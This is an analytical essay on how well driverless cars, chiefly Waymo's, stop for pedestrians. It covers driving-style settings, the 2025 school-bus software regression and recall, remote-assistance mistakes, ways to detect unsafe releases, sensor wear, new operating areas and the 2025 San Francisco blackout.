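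An earlier Tesla feature shows how such a setting can weaken a rule that protects pedestrians. It let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if they detected no pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. In 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable it. A full stop gives a pedestrian time and space even if the software hasn't detected her. With a rolling stop, her safety depends much more on being detected, and the software is most likely to miss her if she is small, half hidden or in the dark.

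A supervising driver can at least brake when the chosen driving style is wrong for the street. Nobody can do that in a driverless car, and Waymo doesn't appear to let passengers choose a style. Offering a choice that affected yielding would be a mistake, because passengers would save time by making pedestrians wait longer.

### The cost of too much caution

A car that stops too readily also causes harm. The California State Assembly summarises a letter describing 9-1-1 calls about driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes for several minutes to hours. Complaints continued after Waymo changed its cars' driving style. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader describes cars that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams.

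Yet many of these stops have little to do with yielding. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program their cars to stop and request remote assistance when the software can't determine what to do. A car that sits at a dead traffic light for 20 minutes needs better software or a faster human response, and making it less likely to stop at crosswalks would not help.

A sudden stop for a pedestrian can also cause a rear-end crash. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites several studies in which human drivers followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, which would leave less room to stop. One group of researchers found that drivers could also exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them, but another doubted this and argued that the reaction depends on how much a driver trusts the technology. Waymo's record so far shows no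 sign that its cars are rear-ended unusually often. If they were, the best remedy would be to yield earlier and brake more gently.

Defenders of assertive driving can also argue that people who step out without priority will take advantage of a car that always gives way, as the game of chicken predicts. That argument doesn't apply to people in a marked crosswalk, because the law intends cars to wait for them.

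### Who pushes on the setting

Passengers want short trips. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo's cars, told Bindley that until recently she wouldn't take one downtown because they weren't agile enough, but now she does. A cautious car can therefore lose its owner customers, while pedestrians who have to wait a few seconds at the kerb rarely complain.

Yielding more readily would probably add little direct cost. If it added a minute to every ride, Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would take about 8,300 more hours, which is the work of 50 cars running day and night, or about 1% of the fleet. Commercial pressure to yield less is more likely to come from impatient passengers and competition with other taxis than from the cost of the extra cars.

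Waymo has already put customers' wishes ahead of a traffic rule in at least one case. Christopher White, who runs the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, says in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* that Waymo called keeping out of bike lanes "too high a bar" because customers expect to be dropped off there. This is an opponent's account, but a cyclist is suing Waymo because a passenger opened a door into the cyclist during a drop-off in a bike lane.

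Liability, however, gives makers a reason to keep the cars cautious, because an injured pedestrian can sue. Sellers, in *Robotaxi hooligans*, expects underwriters and claims handlers to watch the change in driving style closely. But insurers pay for injuries, so they have little reason to care if a car makes a pedestrian wait but doesn't hit them.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, including by failing to yield (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). The company must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car put others at risk (California DMV, 2026). The notices carry no fine, according to Popular Science's *What happens when driverless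 cars break the law?*, but regulators consider them when deciding whether a company keeps its permit. The department doesn't appear to have published how many notices it has received, or how many involve pedestrians.

Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that a new state law will establish local penalties from July 2028 for robotaxi companies whose cars block emergency services for more than 30 minutes. The rule is sensible, but companies will then face a set penalty for cars that stay stopped too long and only an uncertain threat to their permits for cars that don't stop at crosswalks. If regulators don't carry out that threat, California will have given companies a reason to make their cars less cautious.

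The federal regulator NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica crash covers the "intended behavior" of Waymo's cars in and around school zones, according to SlashGear's *'Horrifying Wake Up Call'*. That includes how readily the cars are set to give way, which matters because a car that behaves as its designers intended can still be too aggressive for a street full of children.

### A standard someone could check

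Waymo's statements about its driving style are too general to test. Ludwick told Bindley that the system "is designed to respect the rules of the road", but added that those rules can conflict. He gave no minimum rate of yielding, and it is unclear whether any other maker has publicly committed to one.

A useful commitment would be narrow. For example, a company could promise that its cars, when travelling at up to 25 mph on a dry road, will yield to at least 95% of people who step into a marked crosswalk 35 metres or more ahead. At 25 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes gently needs about 31 metres to stop, so the hardware can easily stop the car in time.

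Yielding is also much easier to measure than injuries. Estimating an injury rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but if the true yielding rate were 95%, 400 staged crossings would be enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points. Fowler did more than 20 on his own street. A city could stage 400 at a range of crosswalks, with adults of different ages and some wheelchair users, and repeat them after every major software release.

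## Can a software update undo safe stopping?

In September 2025, because of a new software release, Waymo's driverless cars began to drive on after stopping for school buses whose red lights were still flashing. Engineers call it a regression when a behaviour that worked in an earlier release fails in a later one. The cars hit nobody, and the fault was in yielding rather than emergency braking. A year later, federal investigators were still asking whether Waymo's repair had worked.

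### The release of August 2025

Waymo gives its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", including city buses and school buses. For example, if a robotaxi stops where a city bus needs to pull out, it can move to make room.

The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

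A fault like this is easy to miss because each part can pass its own test. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average than the old ones, and the feature for making room was an old one. The fault appeared only when both ran together near a stopped school bus, and even then only sometimes. To catch it, engineers would have had to test the complete software over many school bus stops, from the first flashing light until the bus folded its stop arm away.

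| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the changed predictions |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it broadly across the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on too early |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
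| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars |

Waymo reports no collisions from the fault, and says the cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars drove past the buses. That is believable, since the fault was in how the cars decided who had priority. But the cars did not keep the distance from people that yielding is meant to preserve. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a car that drove past a bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road".

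An incident in Atlanta on 22 September prompted the federal investigation. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then steered round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

Waymo took eight weeks from the first known event to finish installing the fix. That is quick compared with a recall that requires owners to visit a garage. But its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so they covered about 16 million miles in that time.

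Waymo finished installing the fix before it decided to file a recall. On 24 November, a week after the installation was complete, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether a fix existed and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided to file one eight days later.

### Reports from before the release

The August release can't explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* reports that the city's public schools had recorded six cases since May 2025, which was three months before the release. In at least three of the six videos, the car crossed a double yellow line to get around the bus. In the others, it slowed or stopped briefly and then continued.

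Waymo's statement that the behaviour appeared only with the August release may still be true of that fault. Earlier cars could have passed buses for another reason, such as not recognising the stop arm. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it considered earlier incidents very likely, given how far the cars had driven.

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version in each incident over the previous three years, and for every relevant change to the system since March 2020. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With Waymo's answers, which don't appear to be public, investigators could distinguish the regression from any older weakness and calculate a failure rate per encounter.

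### Did the fix work?

The Austin school district had counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars by 19 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA five of them had occurred that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". That conclusion was premature, because Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software.

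The later incidents are harder to excuse. Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Atlanta's count had reached nine by then, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

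These counts show that the fix was incomplete, but not whether it helped. Excluding holidays, Austin recorded 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks of school before the fix was complete, and five in roughly five weeks afterwards. Without any improvement, the fleet would have averaged about seven violations over five weeks, and would have had five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

Some of the remaining trouble may have been in recognising the buses' signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions. Changing how the car ranks its priorities would not help if it couldn't detect that the red lights were on.

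The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Waymo should have accepted some restriction, because its cars had a known fault and the repair was unproven. The request covered only a few hours a day in one city, which weakens the argument Waymo could make that its passengers would have switched to human drivers, who injure pedestrians more often. Koopman suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

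On 25 March 2026, another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The NTSB doesn't appear to have published a final report on any of these cases.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, The Straits Times reports. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. A recall query is not a finding that the remedy failed, but it can lead to a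 demand for a new or wider recall.

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the cars also drove much farther after it than before it. They drove about 18 million miles from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and about 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. If the number of incidents had been the same in both periods, the rate per mile would have fallen by about four-fifths. The fix may therefore have prevented many incidents without eliminating them. Some of the later incidents could also have had different causes.

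Waymo replies that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March 2026. If true, this is stronger evidence than anything available in January. Austin had about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. At the autumn 2025 rate, Waymo would have received nearly 30 citations there in that time. A drop from nearly 30 to zero is very unlikely to be luck, even if some violations were missed. The claim comes from Waymo, but the district could check it against its bus camera footage.

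If it is true, a later release probably achieved what the November fix did not. The query would then be slightly out of date, because it concerns a remedy from 2025 and the cars have presumably had several releases since. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. Waymo has a point, but a regulator still needs to check old fixes, because a company that wrongly declares a fault repaired may do so again with a more dangerous one.

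### A wrong answer from a person

In the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, the software correctly stopped the car, but the car then passed the bus because a remote-assistance agent mistakenly answered "No". According to the NTSB, four other vehicles had already passed the bus by the time the agent replied. That may have made the wrong answer seem more plausible, although the board has not explained the mistake.

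*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, collects replies from seven companies about their remote staff. All said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said its system "can also reject" suggestions. The January case undermines that assurance. The safeguard is likely to be weakest when agents give advice, because a car requests help when its software has low confidence and so often has little basis for rejecting the answer.

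In the report, the senator asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a delayed connection was to blame. Neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the concern about missing licences applies to Waymo's overseas staff. Waymo says the average delay for its American agents is 150 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters when a bus is stopped for many seconds.

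A better safeguard would have the car ask a second agent before moving if the first says that the bus has no active signals, because a mistake could put a child at risk. If the first agent says that the signals are active, the car should stay where it is without a second check, since a mistake would only make the passenger wait briefly. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. The real gain would be smaller because they would be looking at the same images.

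Remote assistance can also get worse without any change to the software in the car. New staff may be less experienced, or a redesigned screen may hide a school bus's stop arm. Rewording the question put to staff could change how often they answer it correctly. A company that tests every driving release but not its remote-assistance screens would miss this kind of regression. In its information request, NHTSA asks Waymo how it designs and changes that interface.

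### Are the cars still better than human drivers?

In December 2025, Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. After the January incidents, its chief safety officer still called their performance "superior to human drivers", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He noted that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

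Whether Waymo's cars did better than human drivers depends on their share of the vehicles that meet stopped buses. Waymo had 24 violations in about half a school year, or roughly 50 a year, which is one for every 200 by human drivers. Its cars did better than people if they made up more than one in 200 of those vehicles, and ten times worse if they made up only one in 2,000, as Koopman suggests. Austin's human drivers had also been improving, which makes the comparison harder for Waymo.

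There is no published figure for Waymo's share. The company says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country, so it could largely settle the argument by publishing its violations per encounter. Until it does, its claim about autumn 2025 has no public support.

The claim is more plausible for the months since March. Human drivers in Austin commit 5,000 of these violations a year. If Waymos made up one in 1,000 of the vehicles meeting stopped school buses there and broke the law at the same rate, they would have had about three citations in 20 weeks of school, and the chance of having none would have been about 6%. But human drivers break this law so often that doing better than them is a low standard.

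### Do old miles vouch for new software?

Koopman sees a problem for Waymo whether the school-bus failures were old or new. If its cars had always passed stopped buses, the company either didn't know or didn't act until others complained. If the failures were new, the millions of earlier miles were driven with different software and didn't predict how the new software would behave around school buses.

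The recall report and Atlanta's records suggest that both were partly true. The August release caused a new fault, but cars were already passing buses in May. Koopman also argues that safety claims based on accumulated miles are weaker if new software can fail in ways those miles didn't reveal.

Waymo's defenders can reasonably reply that an update usually leaves the sensors, the brakes and most of the software unchanged, so much of the evidence from earlier miles should still apply. Waymo also tests its releases before installing them, partly in simulation, and installs them in stages. Its injury record has held up through many releases, with only two pedestrian injuries in the latest 100 million miles. A reader of Koopman's article adds that a car that does worse in some rare situations may still be worth having if it prevents many more injuries overall.

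How much carries over depends on the kind of update. Engineers can list the lines they changed in software written by hand. Retraining a neural network can alter every number in it, even if the new training data concern only school buses. Most of its behaviour will probably stay the same, but nobody can read through the changes to see where it won't. The August release also shows that changing one part can make another work worse.

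Installing a release in stages helps with common faults much more than with rare ones. Waymo's August release apparently ran on fewer cars for nearly four weeks, but the first known event came only after the broad installation in mid-September. This isn't surprising, because the whole fleet received only about 1.7 citations a week at the fault's peak. At that rate, a twentieth of the fleet would have received one about every 12 weeks.

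Waymo's record is better evidence about its release process than about any single release. Suppose the company had issued 30 releases and none had seriously damaged the cars' braking. By the rule of thumb used for encounters, the chance of the next release doing so could still be as high as 10%. The crash record alone can't show that the true chance is lower, but it probably is much lower, because engineers test for braking faults more thoroughly than for unusual traffic laws.

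On balance, miles driven on old software are some evidence of how new software will behave, particularly for basic braking for a clearly visible adult. But Koopman is right that they can't guarantee any particular behaviour after an update, as the school buses show.

### Other repairs

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the school-bus case, the software had also followed a sensible priority when another should have come first.

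By 29 June, Waymo had installed new software on all its driverless cars. But the cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall and kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. Waymo had refused to take a similar precaution around Austin's school buses.

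The recall over police hand signals, which Waymo filed the same day, followed a collision on 8 May. A car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. As with the school buses, the car stopped correctly but moved off too soon. The software has to keep track of why the car is waiting, even when the reason is out of sight. This matters for pedestrians too, because a passing van can briefly hide someone who is halfway across the road.

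A software repair may have helped even if failures recur afterward. But repeated failures show that we can judge whether an update worked only by how the cars drive later, not by the company's statement that it made the update.

### Why injuries reveal a bad release too late

Suppose an update made the cars worse at braking for pedestrians. Injury statistics would be a very slow way to find out. At about 4 million miles a week, a release that Waymo uses for six weeks covers 24 million miles. At the overall rate of seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, the expected number for that release is

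24 × 7 / 271.3 ≈ 0.62

A bad release may therefore have no such crashes, just as a good one often will. The table uses the same Poisson formula as before.

| True injury rate | Expected crashes in six weeks | Chance of none | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.6 | 54% | 2.5% |
| Three times as high | 1.9 | 16% | 28% |
| Ten times as high | 6.2 | 0.2% | 95% |

If a regulator investigated every release with three or more crashes, it would miss a tripling of the injury rate more than 70% of the time. If it investigated every release with two or more, it would catch the tripling 55% of the time but also investigate 13% of releases that were no worse than before. With a new release every six weeks, that is about one false alarm a year.

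The regulator would need data from about 155 million miles on the same release to have about an 85% chance of detecting a tripling, with a 2% chance of a false alarm. Waymo would need nine months to drive that far, and by then it would have replaced the software several times.

A tripling that lasted six weeks would cause only about one extra injury crash, which is a reason not to exaggerate the danger of a single bad release. But if nobody noticed the fault, it could carry over into later releases and keep causing injuries. One extra crash would barely change Waymo's total, so a good overall record doesn't show that every release was safe.

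Comparisons with human drivers are even less sensitive to a worse release. Waymo estimates that human drivers injure pedestrians at 13 times the rate its cars do, so a release that injured pedestrians ten times as often as before would still injure them less often than human drivers.

### Earlier signals

To find a regression sooner, engineers need to count something more common than injuries, such as near misses. They might define a near miss as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 mph. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every injury crash (an invented ratio). The fleet would then have about ten near misses in a normal week and about 31 if the rate tripled. An alarm set at 18 would detect the tripling in the first week more than 99% of the time, and would go off by mistake in about one normal week in 50.

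Judging a release by its near misses works only if near misses and injuries rise together. An update could make the cars pass people more closely while still braking reliably for anyone who moved into their path, so near misses would rise without more injuries. Injuries could also rise without more near misses, for example if the cars could no longer detect people lying on the road but improved with everyone else. Near misses should therefore prompt an investigation, but they aren't enough to establish whether a release is safe.

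Hard braking is common and easy to log, but harder to interpret. The cars would brake hard more often if the software started detecting pedestrians half a second late, but less often if it stopped detecting some of them altogether, so the figures could seem to improve as the software got worse. More hard braking could also mean that the cars are braking when there is no hazard, or that more people are stepping out because they trust the cars.

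The distance at which a car first responds to a pedestrian is more useful, because engineers can measure it even when nothing goes wrong. At 25 mph, detecting people half a second later shortens that distance by 5.6 metres. If the distance typically varies by about 10 metres between encounters, the average over 10,000 encounters would be uncertain by only about 0.1 metres, so even a loss of half a metre would stand out. Waymo's fleet would need between a few hours and 18 days to collect that many encounters, depending on which of the two invented encounter rates is closer to the truth. Engineers would have to compare similar encounters, since a rainy week or a new city could also shift the average.

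Engineers can look for some changes in behavior before any car has the new release by running it on recordings of earlier drives and listing every case where it would act differently from the old one. If the old software waited for a pedestrian and the new one would go, a person can review that case. A recording can't show how other people would have reacted to the new software's different action, so engineers need to simulate what happens next. To catch a fault like the one around school buses, the recordings must also include enough stopped buses.

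Waymo identified the fault in October 2025, while analysing why its cars were committing more of one traffic violation, passing school buses with their stop arms out. Injury records would not have revealed the fault, because there were no injuries.

Violations can be counted only if someone or something detects them. In the January case, an automatic count based on the agent's answer would have missed the violation, but the district's cameras recorded it. Koopman thinks most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have automated cameras, while Atlanta relied more on people witnessing violations. If an update made the cars less likely to yield at ordinary crosswalks, Waymo might find the change in its own logs, but the public would have to rely on pedestrians like Fowler noticing that fewer cars were stopping for them.

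## What keeps the cars stopping as they age and enter new places?

Even if its software never changes, a driverless car can get worse at stopping for pedestrians as its tyres lose tread, grit scratches its lenses, and the streets around it change. Companies can slow the wear with maintenance and prepare for new surroundings with tests. In most places, the law lets them decide how much maintenance and testing to do.

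### Longer stops

Suppose worn tyres on a damp road reduce a car's maximum deceleration from 8 to 6 m/s². At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, the braking distance increases by a third:

13.4² / (2 × 8) = 11.2 m

13.4² / (2 × 6) = 15.0 m

At 30 mph, a half-second response adds 6.7 metres to the stopping distance, whether the tyres are good or worn. If a pedestrian is standing just beyond the point where the car with good tyres would stop, the car with worn tyres hits her at about 15 mph. The software could make up for the lost grip by driving at just under 27 mph, but only if it detected the loss. Grip is hard to measure in ordinary driving because tyres barely slip under gentle braking.

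Tread matters mainly on wet roads, where the grooves clear water from under the tyre. In 2018 the American Automobile Association braked cars from 60 mph on a wet surface. A car needed about 87 feet (27 metres) more to stop on tyres with about 3 mm of tread, which is still legal, than on new ones. The difference would be much smaller at city speeds.

An electric robotaxi's motors do most of the gentle slowing, so its brake pads last longer, but the discs can rust from lack of use. An emergency may be the first time in days that the car has used its friction brakes hard. No company appears to have published how its cars' stopping distances change with age.

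Robotaxis also wear out quickly because they drive so far. Waymo's fleet covered about 550,000 miles a day in the spring and had 3,871 cars in June, so each averaged about 140 miles a day, or 50,000 a year, roughly four times what a typical American car covers.

### Dirty, damaged and misaligned sensors

Wipers can clear the view of a camera behind the windscreen, but the cameras around the rest of the body are usually exposed to mud and spray (*WoodScape*, 2019). In *VALISENS* (2025), an object detector's score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened in two steps. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects the detector finds with how accurately it places them. A loss of more than half is too large to ignore, although the score doesn't measure what share of pedestrians the detector missed, and a robotaxi has other sensors.

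Washing can't fix every fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dust that settles on the image sensor itself and leaves fixed dark spots in the picture. Salt and humidity can also corrode the housing's seals, and liquid that gets in can short-circuit the camera. A dead camera is dangerous, but it is easier to notice than a slightly hazy one, whose picture changes little from day to day.

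A clean sensor can still point in the wrong direction, perhaps after a minor collision or a careless repair. If a lidar unit is turned one degree to the side, a pedestrian 40 metres away will appear about 70 centimetres from her true position. The software may then place her on the pavement when she is at the edge of the lane. If the camera is still straight, the software may also treat the lidar and camera detections as two different people.

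A camera's tilt can affect its distance estimates, because some camera software judges how far away a person is from the angle between the horizon and the person's feet. For a camera 1.5 metres above the ground and a person 40 metres away, that angle is about 2.1 degrees. An error of half a degree can make the person appear to be 52 metres away, and a car that relied on the estimate would start braking too late. Lidar would give the right distance, so this matters most for cars that rely on cameras.

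### Noticing the decline

Software can look for dirt in the camera image. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes three responses: starting a cleaning system, giving the camera's detections less weight, or switching them off. It helps to find out which part of the image is dirty and keep using the rest, because switching a camera off for every speck of dirt would leave the car partly blind needlessly. One cleaning system, in *SoildNet* (2019), sprays warm water from a separate tank. Depot staff can easily refill the tank, but a private owner may forget to.

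The checks work well in tests. The best program in *VALISENS* scored 0.98 out of 1 at recognising bad weather, blocked lenses and permanent camera defects. Real dirt may be harder to recognise. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), researchers at the parts maker Valeo trained their detector on artificial dirt because they couldn't film the same scene through a clean lens and a dirty one while driving. A program that recognises mud may still miss fine scratches that build up over a year.

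A company can better detect gradual decline by comparing the cars in its fleet with each other. The distance at which a car first responds to a pedestrian can reveal a failing sensor as well as a bad release. If that distance typically varies by 10 metres between encounters, a loss of two metres in one car begins to stand out after 100 encounters. A car that drives 140 miles a day and has an encounter every 10 miles would reach that number in a week. If encounters happen only every 1,000 miles, it would take about two years, and the company would need to compare something more common, such as how far away the car first detects people on the pavement.

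A false alarm would only mean inspecting the car at the depot. A company could also park every car in front of the same target each night and check that all the car's sensors agree on where the target is. Companies may already do both, but they don't appear to publish the results.

The injury record is weak evidence about old cars. Waymo's recall of its whole fleet in November 2026 covered about 1,400 more cars than its recall in December 2025, so nearly a third of the cars, or more, had joined the fleet less than a year earlier. If cars became worse at stopping in their sixth year, the injury totals would barely show it yet.

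### When a private owner has to do it

A robotaxi company has trained mechanics, and it loses money and reputation if its cars hit people. A private owner may put off buying tyres because money is short, or have a bumper repaired at a garage that doesn't know there is a radar behind it. Replacing a windscreen can move the camera slightly, so someone has to recalibrate the camera. Some private owners will be careless about maintenance, and pedestrians can't tell which ones.

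Private owners can't yet buy the kind of driverless car that Waymo runs. If they could, many of the cars would probably still be in use after the maker stopped updating them. Cars on American roads are nearly 13 years old on average, and few makers of consumer electronics support a product for that long. Without updates, known faults would stay in the car. Its map would also go out of date, so it might be missing a crosswalk that the city had painted the year before.

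American law requires carmakers to repair safety defects for free for 15 years after the first sale. That helps only if somebody identifies the fault as a defect and the maker still exists. Cruise stopped operating its robotaxis within about 14 months of its crash in San Francisco. It would be safest for the automated driving to switch off when support ends, leaving a car that a human can drive. Owners would hate this, and it wouldn't work for a car without a steering wheel. Makers should therefore have to state at the time of sale how long they will support the system and what will happen afterwards.

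### Roads the software hasn't learned

A detector learns from pictures of particular places and can do worse elsewhere. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2021) found that detectors that did very well on images from the collection they were trained on did markedly worse on images from another. Training on larger and more varied collections narrowed the gap. *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020) found a similar drop in programs that locate cars in three dimensions, mostly because American cars are bigger. Correcting for the difference in average size recovered much of the loss, so some of these failures are easy to fix once someone notices them.

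Those were research detectors, trained on a much narrower range of scenes than a robotaxi's software. But commercial systems can also encounter things their makers didn't plan for. In 2017 Volvo said that its animal detection system, developed around moose and similar animals, had trouble with kangaroos. The software judged distance by where an animal touched the ground, so a kangaroo in mid-hop looked farther away than it was. On city streets, people ride new kinds of scooter, and delivery robots and other vehicles keep appearing that weren't there when engineers collected their data.

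Waymo's injury figures are based entirely on miles driven where snow is rare or absent, so they are almost no evidence about how its cars would perform on a snowy street. If packed snow limits deceleration to 2 m/s², a quick-reacting car at 25 mph needs about 37 metres to stop, compared with 14.5 on a dry road. Snow also makes driving harder for the software, because it hides kerbs and lane markings, and snowbanks force people to walk in the road. The figures don't cover driving on the left either. GSMinfo reports that Waymo's next planned cities include Toronto, where it snows every winter, and London and Tokyo, where cars keep to the left.

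Any weakness matters more on faster roads because cars need more distance to stop. At 65 mph, even a car that reacts quickly needs about 75 metres on a dry road, five times as far as at 25 mph. The few people on foot on freeways include construction workers and police officers. Waymo began freeway service in three metropolitan areas in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. By mid-November 2026, it had suspended freeway rides everywhere for the second time that year, after its cars again entered closed lanes.

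Water has been a similar problem. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were driving into flooded streets. It also recalled more than 3,000 cars over the fault, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but two cars still got stuck in San Francisco before it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

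Pausing service in a storm is the right policy, because cars kept in the depot can't hit anyone. But the cars therefore drive few miles in the worst weather, so we can't judge from their record how well they would stop in it.

### Before a city opens

Waymo prepares for a new city with closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Companies typically start by having people drive the cars to map the streets. Next, the software drives with a human supervisor. The cars then carry employees without a supervisor, and finally members of the public.

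Testing in a new city finds the common local differences, such as an unusual traffic light or pedestrians who cross between trams, but is much less likely to find rare ones. Suppose a type of failure happens once every million miles in that city. A company that tests there for 200,000 miles has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. If the company then runs 100 cars for 140 miles a day each, the failure will happen about every ten weeks.

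Testers can stage some rare events on a closed course, but only the ones they think of. Testing in a city can also miss a season. A company that tests from April to September and opens in October hasn't tested there in winter.

The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 and forecasts between 700,000 and three million in 40 to 80 major cities by 2035. If that forecast is even roughly right, most robotaxis in 2035 will operate in cities that today's safety record does not cover.

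### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area.

Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. They sometimes ask a human agent to confirm. Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late, and waiting cars blocked the junctions (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

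Such a system can jam if it has too few agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes and ask for help one time in ten. Together they send 16 requests a minute. If the agents can answer 20 a minute, hardly any car waits long. With half as many agents, who can answer only ten a minute, the queue grows until about 300 cars are stuck. The 500 cars still moving then send ten requests a minute, so the queue stops growing, but each stuck car waits about half an hour.

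Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this. The cars' everyday record would not have revealed it either, since signals normally fail a few at a time.

The stalled cars hindered the emergency response. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but Lurie was still asking more than two hours later whether the cars were off the roads. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone with it, GSMinfo reports.

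None of these accounts mentions a car hitting a pedestrian. The cars failed by stopping for too long, which is safer for pedestrians nearby than failing to stop, but not for the patient in a delayed ambulance. Pedestrians had also lost their walk signals, so they depended entirely on drivers and driverless cars to give way.

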